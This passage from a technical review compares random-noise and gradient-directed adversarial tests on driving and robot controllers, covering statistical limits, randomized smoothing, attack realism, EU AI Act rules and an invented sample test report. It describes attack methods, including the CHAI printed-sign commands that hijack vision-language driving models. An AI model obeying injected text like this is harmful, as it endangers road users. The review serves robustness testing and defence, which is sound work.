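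These results come from the same benchmark as those of Zhang, Tao and colleagues, with the same kind of noise at nearly the same size. Yet the noise had no visible effect on OpenVLA, while it caused about a quarter of the tasks to fail on the controllers that Li and colleagues tested. Either the controllers differ in their sensitivity to noise, or the test set-ups differ in a way that affects the results, such as where the noise enters. The attack may also have been too weak to show the full gap between it and random noise, because Li and colleagues optimised a differentiable substitute for the action output but measured failures with the normal procedure.

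*Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the internal states of the driving model Alpamayo, using a random change of equal size as a control. A change in the direction computed from gradients moved the planned path about 54 times as far as one in a random direction.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Controller and measure | Clean | Random noise | Gradient-directed perturbation | Sizes matched? |
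|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, ε = 1 | Steering network, mean absolute deviation | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.4779 | Yes, in L∞ and L2 |
| Kos and Song | Pong network, size needed for serious harm | | β between 0.02 and 0.05 | ε = 0.001 or less | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | UniAD, path error | 1.08 m | 1.30 m | 2.33 m | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | ST-P3, path error | 1.58 m | 4.07 m | 3.37 m | No |
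| Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 8/255 | OpenVLA, failed tasks | 23.5% | 23.9% | 100% | In nominal L∞ limit only |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA, failed tasks | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | In patch area only |
| Li and colleagues, about 8/255 | Two robot controllers, failed tasks | 1.9%, 1.6% | 29.0%, 24.8% | 50.8%, 47.2% | In L∞ limit only |
| Feng and colleagues | Alpamayo's internal states, shift in planned path | 0 | 2.6 mm | 142 mm | Yes, in the norm of the internal change |

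Only the experiments by Wu and Feng measure a change in output with properly matched perturbation sizes, and both found large ratios. Noise did more harm than the attack only on ST-P3, in a test with unmatched sizes and an unknown pixel scale. A tester who gets a similar result should check the size of the noise and the strength of the attack before concluding that the model is unusual.

The table is not a good basis for predicting the ratio for a new driving model. A tester who finds a ratio of 50 in steering deviation can compare it with the ceiling for that model's input size, but not with the twofold gap in failed tasks that Li and colleagues found.

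### Controllers with few inputs

If cancellation causes the gap, controllers with few inputs should have a much smaller gap. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that takes the car's speed and heading and the relative distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles, but no image. If each of these is a single number, the controller has 2 + 6 × 3 = 20 inputs. It outputs an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 metres per second squared.

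For a linear model with 20 equally important inputs, FGSM moves the output 5.7 times as far as random sign noise does on average. The table compares this ratio across input sizes. Its last two columns give the chance that a single noise draw, or at least one of 100 draws, reaches half the FGSM effect.

| Inputs | Example | Highest ratio of effects | One draw | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Speed, heading and six vehicles | 5.7 | 4% | 98% |
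| 40 | One vehicle's position at 20 moments | 8.0 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 1,764 | Pong frame | 53 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 153,600 | Colour image of 160 × 320 pixels | 491 | practically zero | practically zero |

A random test of a 20-input controller can therefore come close to the worst case. A tester who can run the controller but cannot compute its gradient could even try every pattern of signs, since there are only about a million. In a linear model, one of these patterns gives the strongest perturbation within the L∞ budget.

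The 40-input row represents a small trajectory predictor, a model that uses a vehicle's recent positions to forecast where it will go. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which slight changes to the recorded paths of nearby vehicles led to wrong predictions and affected the car's own planning. Real predictors may use a map and the positions of many vehicles. With 20 two-coordinate positions for each of ten vehicles, the input has 400 numbers and the highest ratio is about 25.

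The published comparisons on image-based controllers can't confirm that the gap shrinks as the number of inputs falls. Pong has about a hundredth as many inputs as the steering network, but Kos and Song measured the perturbation size needed to damage play rather than output deviation, and their noise also changed the brightness. Li and colleagues found a small gap in controllers with large image inputs, so something other than a low input count must have caused it. A proper test would measure the output deviation of a 20-input controller under random sign noise and under FGSM, and check whether the ratio between the two stays below about six.

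A perturbation budget of 0.1 means different things for a distance in metres and a heading in radians, so the tester has to scale each input before applying a common ε. Some perturbations are also physically impossible, such as one that makes a vehicle jump three metres between two recorded positions. Excluding them affects both the noise and the attack, and independent noise will produce more of these jumps than a search that has to keep the path smooth.

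A controller that shows a small gap at a single moment may still be vulnerable to a planned sequence of perturbations. Fan and colleagues train an adversary by reinforcement learning and reward it only for collisions. At each moment the adversary picks a target acceleration for the car, and a gradient method computes the change to the inputs meant to produce it. The adversary can choose a perturbation with a small immediate effect if it sets up a collision later, which independent noise could do only by luck. A comparison of collisions could therefore show a gap much larger than 5.7, even for a perfectly linear controller.

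### Whether training for one test helps with the other

Developers often add noisy or attacked images to the training data. Training on attacks should help against noise more reliably than training on noise helps against attacks, as a linear steering model with weights w shows. Independent noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel adds σ²‖w‖₂² to the average squared error, so training on noise pushes the L2 norm of the weights down. An FGSM attack of size ε moves the output by ε‖w‖₁, so training on attacks pushes the L1 norm down. The L2 norm is never larger than the L1 norm, so a small L1 norm also limits the effect of noise. A small L2 norm protects much less against attacks, because the L1 norm can still be √d times as large for an image with d pixels.

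Noise penalises the weights about as heavily as an attack of size ε when its standard deviation σ is roughly ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. On Wu and colleagues' steering network, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ was about 191 at ε = 1. Noise equivalent to an attack of one pixel level would therefore need a standard deviation of about 191 levels, and the road would no longer be visible.

The size of the noise may explain why two experiments on noise training disagree. The digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on sign noise as large as the attack gained hardly any resistance to FGSM. Kos and Song retrained their Pong network with noise at β = 0.05 and 0.1, and it became more resistant to FGSM. Their noise was far larger than the attack, with a random part whose standard deviation was 14 to 29 times the smallest ε they tested. That is not far from 42, the maximum ratio needed under the linear model for a 42 × 42 frame.

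Kos and Song also retrained the network on FGSM images. They suggest that this may work better than retraining on noise, and they report that the network withstood FGSM perturbations much larger than those it was trained on. They published these results as plots. They tested the retrained networks only with FGSM, so there is no result for noise after either kind of training. They warn that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed.

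One result also suggests that the resistance may not be real. Kos and Song mapped the network's chosen action as they moved a frame along the FGSM direction and along a random one. After retraining, the map seemed even more fragmented than before, whereas a less sensitive network should have larger areas where the action stays the same. Retraining may instead have made the gradient at the clean frame a poor guide to effective perturbations, in which case PGD with several starts would be a stronger attack than FGSM.

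Zhang, Wang and colleagues report results for two driving planners, UniAD and VAD, before and after fine-tuning on attacks. They fine-tuned the planners in four conventional ways and then with their own method, which also perturbs the signals between modules and adjusts the weight of each module's loss. In the table, path errors are in metres, and AutoAttack is a combination of several attacks.

| Test | UniAD, original | UniAD, conventional average | UniAD, module-wise | VAD, original | VAD, conventional average | VAD, module-wise |
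|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.37 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| L∞ PGD | 2.43 | 2.10 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.42 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

On UniAD, the module-wise method clearly reduced the damage from the stronger attacks, but it increased planning error on clean images by 0.20 m. Conventional training appears very effective against FGSM but does poorly against AutoAttack. The conventionally trained planners were closer to the recorded path under FGSM, on average, than on clean images, so FGSM no longer worked as an attack on them.

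Conventional training made VAD worse in every row. Its error on clean images rose by 0.51 m, more than any of these attacks except AutoAttack had added to the original model's error. Against the standard attacks, the module-wise method reduced VAD's error by at most 0.11 m, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues claim 0.58 m in their text. They report a reduction of 0.54 m against an attack that, like the module-wise training, perturbs the model's internal signals as well as the images.

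The VAD results suggest two further problems. PGD was slightly weaker than FGSM on the original model, which suggests a poor search. After module-wise training, the error was 1.08 m on clean images but 0.89 m under L∞ PGD. The first figure is also the clean error of the original UniAD, so it may be a copying mistake. The error was only 0.73 m under perturbations made for the original VAD and 0.72 m under those made for UniAD, which suggests that the true clean error was no higher than about that. Perturbations made for conventionally trained models raised the error to 1.23 m.

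Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested their trained model's robustness to noise on six corruptions: contrast, frost, snow, spatter, Gaussian noise and shot noise. They report an average reduction in path error of 0.15 m and show the separate results only in a plot. This is weak evidence that attack training helps against noise, because four of the six corruptions are not noise. If the 0.15 m refers to UniAD, the corruptions must also have been fairly severe, because a model with an error of 1.28 m on clean images can hardly improve by 0.15 m on the 1.30 m that Jiang and colleagues measured for the original UniAD under noise.

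The closed-loop results are hard to use. A universal perturbation cut VAD's driving score in CARLA from 37.7 to 25.6. After module-wise training, the score under attack was 35.4 according to the table, almost a full recovery, but 26.9 according to the text, hardly any recovery. The closed-loop tests did not include random noise.

Xu and colleagues report the most complete pair of tests. They fine-tuned OpenVLA's image encoder on optimised patches, training it to produce the same output with the patch as without it. The table averages the failure rates over the four groups of tasks.

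| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random patch | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Optimised patch, same method as in training | 100% | 65.8% |
| UADA, another patch attack | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| UPA, another patch attack | 97.4% | 61.4% |

After training, the random patch caused hardly more failures than no patch, while the optimised patch still made about two thirds of the tasks fail. Failures under random patches fell by 19.6 points, not the 21.5 that Xu and colleagues give in their text.

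But the training included some nearly random patches. The software replaced the patch with uniform noise every 1,000 iterations and then optimised it in steps of 2/255, so a pixel could take more than a hundred steps to cross its range. Some of the protection against the random patch may therefore come from training on noise. Leaving out the first 130 iterations after each reset would show how much.

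The remaining failures also suggest that the protection was partly specific to the attack used in training. That attack was the strongest before fine-tuning, but UADA was stronger afterwards. If Xu and colleagues did not optimise new patches against the fine-tuned encoder, even the 65.8% failure rate is too low an estimate for an attacker who does.

Training on ordinary corruptions can help with other corruptions. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen and colleagues (2021) trained steering networks on harmful image corruptions, which they selected without using the network's gradient. The networks also steered better under corruptions they had not been trained on.

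| Training | Result under random noise | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pong network, large noise | not reported | more resistant to FGSM |
| Pong network, FGSM | not reported | more resistant to FGSM, possibly more so than after noise training |
| UniAD, module-wise attacks | path error about 0.15 m lower over six corruptions, if the average applies to UniAD | 2.43 m to 1.72 m under L∞ PGD |
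| OpenVLA, optimised patches | 46.7% to 27.2% failures | 100% to 65.8% failures |

The evidence suggests that training on attacks is more likely than training on noise to carry over to the other kind of perturbation. OpenVLA is the best example, but attack training can also make a model worse, as it did with VAD. Noise training carried over to attacks only on the Pong network, where the input was small, the noise was large and FGSM was the only attack. The central comparison is still missing for driving models. It would require training one model on noise and an identical one on attacks, then testing each on both at matched sizes.

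## What a passed or failed test allows a tester to claim

A driving model may show no failures under random noise but fail on most frames under a gradient-directed perturbation. These results are compatible because the first test estimates how often random noise causes failures, while the second searches for a perturbation that causes one.

| Outcome | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
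| No failures in n independent noise trials | The failure rate under this noise is probably below a limit that depends on n | No perturbation of this size causes a failure |
| Some failures under noise | An estimated failure rate, with a margin of error | The same rate under other noise |
| Gradient-directed search finds a failure | A harmful perturbation exists within the budget for this image | Failures are common on the road |
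| Gradient-directed search finds nothing | This search failed | No harmful perturbation exists |

### Counting trials without a failure

If noise causes failures at a true rate p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every rate for which that probability is below 5%. The highest remaining rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

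For 800 trials, this is 0.37%. At 20 frames per second, a camera produces 72,000 frames an hour, so even a rate this low allows many failures.

| Independent trials, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failed frames per hour at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 5,200 |
| 800 | 0.37% | 270 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 22 |
| 216,000 | 0.0014% | 1 |

One failure among 800 trials raises the limit to about 0.59%. The tester must choose the threshold, the budget and the number of trials before looking at the results, because adjusting a test until it passes invalidates its 95% confidence level.

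The limit also holds only for the kind of noise and images tested, and small technical differences can matter. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an image classifier under severe Gaussian noise. The classifier was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on published JPEG copies of the noisy images.

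### Why video frames are not independent trials

At 20 frames per second, 800 consecutive frames cover 40 seconds of one road in one kind of weather. If a model fails under noise only on wet roads at night, a sunny recording won't reveal it, however many frames it contains. Neighbouring frames also tend to pass or fail together. If the outcome stayed the same throughout each second, the 40 seconds would amount to 40 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 7.2% instead of 0.37%. Even 7.2% would be too optimistic for driving in general, because all 40 trials come from the same drive.

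If the tester adds fresh noise to every frame, the noise draws are independent even though the images are alike, so the 0.37% limit holds for the average failure rate over those 800 frames. It doesn't extend to other roads. If the tester uses one noise pattern for the whole recording, there is only one noise draw, and the limit doesn't hold even for those frames.

To make a claim about a fleet's driving, the tester can pick 800 drives at random and take one random frame from each. In a closed-loop test, each output affects the next image, so each whole run counts as one independent sample. Thirty runs without a lane departure are consistent with a departure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

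### What a gradient-directed search can prove

A failure in a gradient-directed test is easy to confirm because the tester saves the perturbed image, and anyone with the model can run it again. A confirmed failure proves that the model fails on at least one input within the perturbation budget, but does not show how often such inputs occur.

If the tester picks the frames at random, the test can estimate the share of frames that are vulnerable, meaning that a harmful perturbation exists for them. Suppose the search finds a failure on 712 of 800 independent frames. The tester can then claim with 95% confidence that at least about 87% of frames from the same source are vulnerable. The failure rate in ordinary driving may still be practically zero.

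A pass is much weaker evidence, even after all the strength checks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that when a classifier resists known attacks, one can usually say only that "a specific attack was unable to find any" harmful perturbation. Exact verification methods can determine whether one exists, but in 2019 none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes). With NVIDIA's filter sizes, the first layer of Wu and colleagues' steering network alone produces nearly 300,000.

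### Estimating very rare failures

Plain noise trials become expensive when failures are rare. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called adaptive multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For a steering network and uniform noise on one frame, it would work like this:

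1. Draw 10,000 noise patterns and measure the steering deviation that each causes.
2. Find the deviation that only the top tenth reach, say 0.008, and keep those 1,000 patterns.
3. Copy patterns from this group at random until there are 10,000 again. Change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the noise range or brings the deviation below 0.008.
4. Repeat with the new top tenth until the deviation reaches the failure threshold.

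Each full round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If six rounds fall short of the threshold and 40% of the patterns pass it in the seventh, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 × 10⁻⁷.

Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with ten billion draws per property missed the violations of eight. A splitting run typically took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. The method also agreed with plain sampling on an image classifier with about two million weights, close to the size of Wu and colleagues' network but with much smaller images.

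Splitting saves more runs of the model when the failure is rarer. The settings for the collision network were 10,000 patterns and 1,000 small steps, so each round takes ten million runs. For a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, splitting takes six rounds, or 60 million runs, while plain sampling would need about 250 million to estimate the probability to within 10%. At 4 × 10⁻¹², splitting needs about 110 million runs and plain sampling 25 trillion.

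The result is an estimate, not a guaranteed limit. If the small steps don't move the patterns far enough, the method may miss a separate region of failures. If it finds no failure, it also has to stop at some minimum probability, which Webb and colleagues set at e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment. They warn that the method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, because the probability of harmful inputs can be below any such minimum.

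For example, at ε = 1, the attack on Wu and colleagues' network had an average effect well above Deng and colleagues' threshold of 0.3. If the network's response were linear, though, the Hoeffding bound would put the chance of random sign noise reaching 0.3 below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Splitting would stop at the floor and return zero, which a tester could fairly report for noise but could not use to make a claim about attacks.

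### From the failure rate to the nearest failure

Noise trials can also give a rough idea of how far away the nearest failure is. In a linear model, the inputs that fail lie on the far side of a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes failures at a rate μ, the L2 distance from the clean image to that boundary is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. Ford and colleagues give an example with μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest failure at a distance of 0.23.

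The same calculation applies to a steering test in which a tester adds Gaussian noise with σ = 8 levels to one frame of 153,600 values, and none of 800 draws pushes the steering too far right. The failure rate could still be as high as 0.37%, so even in a linear model the tester can only rule out failures closer than 2.67σ, or about 21 levels in the L2 norm. A million draws without a failure extend this distance to only 36 levels. A perturbation that changes every value by one level (ε = 1) has an L2 norm of 392, so even a million draws can't rule out a failure at ε = 1.

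Ford and colleagues compared the distances predicted by the formula with the distances to the nearest errors that PGD could find for several image classifiers. The two were close for most test images, but the fit for a single image can be poor. For one photograph, the formula predicted a particular wrong label at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found it at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. In another example, the paper prints a failure rate of 0.21% and a predicted distance of 0.081, but that rate would give 0.115. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

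Ford and colleagues also suggest using noise to check an apparent success against attacks. They tested several published defences that had seemed robust only because their gradients were useless to attackers, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a driving model passes the gradient-directed test but handles strong noise no better than an ordinary model, its result should therefore be checked further. This check can wrongly cast doubt on a robust model, since one digit classifier whose resistance to small attacks is well established also showed no improvement under noise.

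Passing the gradient-directed test also doesn't guarantee good performance in bad weather. Training on attacks lowered one classifier's accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, and also lowered its accuracy in fog.

### Turning noise trials into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses noise trials to build a new classifier with a proven resistance to attack. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

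$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change this label. Here p_A is the probability of the most common label under noise, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The true probabilities are unknown, so the software uses a lower limit for p_A and an upper limit for p_B. If it takes p_B as 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof covers every classifier that could have produced the observed votes. The worst of these has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation δ. For that classifier, adding δ to the image lowers the winning label's share of the votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R.

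Suppose a network classifies the road as left, straight or right, and labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "straight". With σ = 0.25 on the 0–1 pixel scale, the lower limit for p_A is about 98.9% at 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the guarantee covers perturbations with an L2 norm below R = 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. Spread evenly over an image with 153,600 values, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about 0.37 on the 0–255 scale. FGSM with ε = 1 on the same scale has an L2 norm of 1.54, which is well outside the guarantee.

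More noise gives a larger radius, but it soon hides the road. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, R is only about 3.8σ. Covering ε = 1 then takes noise with a standard deviation of at least 103 levels, and covering ε = 8 takes a standard deviation more than three times the pixel range. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so the problem is somewhat smaller for images from modern cameras.

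The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) equals Ford and colleagues' distance when p_A = 1 − μ. They use it to predict how far a perturbation must move an input before the original model fails, assuming the model's decision boundary is flat. Randomized smoothing guarantees this radius without that assumption, but only for the smoothed model. A tester who gets a radius of R = 0.57 therefore can't claim that the original model withstands perturbations of that size.

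Guaranteeing a larger radius also lowers accuracy, and certification is slow. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. Ordinary accuracy was 67% with the noise level that worked best for the smaller radius and 44% with the level that worked best for the larger one. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, so 800 frames would take about a day. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, and a camera running at 20 frames per second delivers three images in that time. With 100 copies, the classifier also declined to answer on 12% of images, and an attacker could make it decline more often, so a car would need a safe response when that happens.

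### Guarantees for numerical outputs and control

Steering is a continuous value rather than a label, so a guarantee for it takes the form of an interval. The smoothed model returns the median output over many noisy copies of an image. For any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε, this median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the outputs on noisy copies of the clean image.

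In an invented example with σ = 0.5 and ε = 1.54, the percentiles are about 0.1% and 99.9%. If the steering outputs at those percentiles are −0.12 and 0.16, and the median is 0.02, no perturbation of size ε can move the smoothed steering by more than 0.14. Ignoring sampling error in the percentiles, a tester with a threshold of 0.3 could certify this frame. But σ = 0.5 corresponds to 128 levels, and a model would need special training to keep its outputs so close together under that much noise.

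*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) connects such intervals to a vehicle controller. A network estimates from a camera image how well the tyres grip the road, and the controller uses an interval for this estimate to choose a safe speed and keep the car in its lane. The controller keeps its stability guarantee as long as the interval contains the true grip. Allowing for a stronger attack widens the interval, so the car drives more slowly and may eventually stop.

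In the printed theorem, the interval comes from the clean image, which a car under attack doesn't have. The same percentile rule also works in reverse, so the controller can instead compute the interval from the attacked image and widen it by the largest error that the smoothed model makes on clean images. The guarantee then depends on knowing that error, which smoothing doesn't provide.

The tests used images from the CARLA simulator and two collections of real road images. When the model estimated grip as a number, PGD raised the measure of instability from 0 to 200 in all three cases, while the certified controller kept it at 0. On CARLA, the certified controller's speed was 16.78, slightly below the ordinary controller's 16.82 without an attack.

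A second version classified the weather or road surface instead, and smoothing reduced the instability on CARLA from 200 to 6.36 with σ = 0.25, but only to 25 with σ = 1. The table of certified radii for this test seems to have its rows and columns swapped. With these swapped back, the radii closely match the paper's second table and rise from 0.61 to 2.26 as the noise increases, so the car was less stable with the noise level that gave the larger guarantee. The paper gives the attack size as 255 without a clear unit. If this is an L2 norm on the 0–255 scale, it equals 1.0 on the 0–1 scale, which is outside the radius of 0.61.

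Grip estimates are easier to protect than steering predictions because underestimating grip is safe. Yang and colleagues count "snow" as a safe answer on a sunny day, since the only harm is that the car drives too slowly. Steering too far left or right can be dangerous, so a steering interval has to be tightly bounded on both sides.

### Is the attack realistic?

A common objection to gradient-directed tests is that nobody can alter every pixel of a car's camera feed. An attacker who could change the images between the camera and the network would already have access to the car's computers, and might find it easier to send false steering commands. On this view, a failure at ε = 1 has little to do with road safety.

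An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation before the drive, which answers part of the objection, but someone still has to add it to the feed. A sticker on the lens would be badly out of focus and couldn't control individual pixels, so these digital results are weak evidence that a physical attack would work.

The road patch that Jiao and colleagues tested made a simulated car leave its lane by changing the scene itself, so the attack needed no access to the camera feed. A test with a small pixel budget doesn't measure a model's resistance to such a patch.

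*CHAI* (2025), a study led by Luis Burbano, tested a different kind of threat, printed signs with misleading commands placed where vision-language models would read them. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time against the driving model DriveLM and more than 87% of the time on a small robotic vehicle. In one case, the model detected an obstacle but continued because of a printed command to proceed. These attacks work because the model can read, so limiting the size of pixel changes does not protect against them.

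Repeating patterns can confuse cameras even when they contain no words and are made without gradients. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) tested stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views of the same scene. On one commercial camera, simple patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. Half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says this can also happen naturally, for example with the stripes of a fence (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). A test with independent pixel noise, or a gradient-directed test with a small budget, would probably miss this fault.

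The best argument for the worst-case search is that it shows a developer which frames and directions the steering is most sensitive to, far more efficiently than random noise would. It can also show whether a new version of the model has become more sensitive. Both uses are valuable even if there is no attacker. The objection still applies to claims of danger, however. A tester who finds a harmful perturbation on 89% of frames has measured sensitivity, and needs separate evidence about who could deliver the perturbation before calling it a risk on the road.

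### Standards and EU law

The rules for vehicles also separate chance failures from deliberate attacks. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a driving function works as designed but performs badly in some situations, such as fog. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so noise results fit it more naturally than attack results do. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage the risk of cyberattacks on their vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers assessing the robustness of neural networks, including with formal methods. A tester who claims conformity with any of these should cite the clause and edition.

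Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers both kinds of failure. Under paragraph 4, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and random noise tests can provide evidence about this. Under paragraph 5, they must also be resilient against attempts by unauthorised people to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. Gradient-directed tests are relevant to that requirement.

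Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no perturbation budget, failure threshold or acceptable failure rate. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Passing a random-noise or gradient-directed test therefore doesn't establish compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

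Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars that go through EU type approval, the process by which an authority approves a vehicle design before sale. Vehicle type-approval law is listed in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) applies only a few parts of the Act to products covered by that section. After the 2026 amendments, the main ones are Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*.

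The AI Act's high-risk requirements can still apply to cars indirectly. The European Commission's *Article 109* page gives a clause that the Act added to European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which sets safety requirements for type approval. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it adopts certain detailed rules for AI safety components under that regulation. Springlex reproduces a similar clause for Regulation 2018/858, the general law on vehicle type approval. The Commission can adapt the requirements because it only has to take them into account, so a manufacturer's duties depend on the resulting vehicle rules.

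The 2026 amendments did not change this route. The title of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists three regulations it amends: the AI Act, the civil aviation regulation and the machinery regulation. Neither vehicle regulation is among them.

### A sample test report

The model and all the figures below are invented. The first table records the test.

| Item | Entry |
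|---|---|
| Model | Steering network, weights version 4.2, output from −1 (left) to 1 (right) |
| Images | 800 frames, one from each of 800 drives picked at random from a fleet's 2025 recordings; 160 × 320 × 3, 8 bits per value |
| Failure | Output moves more than 0.1 from its value on the clean image; threshold chosen before the test |
| Budget | L∞, 2 levels on the 0–255 scale, at the camera frame before cropping |
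| Random sign noise | One fresh draw per frame; 0 failures in 800; mean absolute deviation 0.0040, largest deviation 0.019 |
| Gradient-directed perturbation | PGD to the left and right, 50 steps of 0.25 levels, five starts each; failures on 712 of 800 frames; mean absolute deviation 0.41 |
| Ratio of effects | About 100 |
| Strength checks | PGD at least as strong as FGSM and gradient-free search on every frame; twice as many starts raised the mean by less than 1% |
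| Closed-loop test | 30 simulated runs per condition, each on a different random route; lane departures: clean 0, noise 0, PGD 27 |

The second table gives the conclusions, with the limits of each beside it.

| Conclusion | Limits |
|---|---|
| Sign noise of this size causes failures on at most 0.37% of frames (95% confidence) | Applies to this noise and to drives like those in the recordings. Allows up to 270 failed frames per hour at 20 frames per second. Gives no evidence about fog, blur or a dirty lens. |
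| A harmful perturbation exists for at least 87% of frames (95% confidence) | Measures sensitivity, and gives no failure rate for ordinary driving. |
| PGD found no harmful perturbation for 88 frames | A stronger search might find one. The test gives no guarantee for these frames. |
| Noise caused no lane departures in 30 runs | The true rate could be as high as 9.5% of runs (95% confidence). The test covered one simulator and its routes. |
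| PGD caused lane departures in 27 of 30 runs | The attacker had the model's weights and full control of the camera feed. The test did not cover road patches, printed signs or stereo patterns. |
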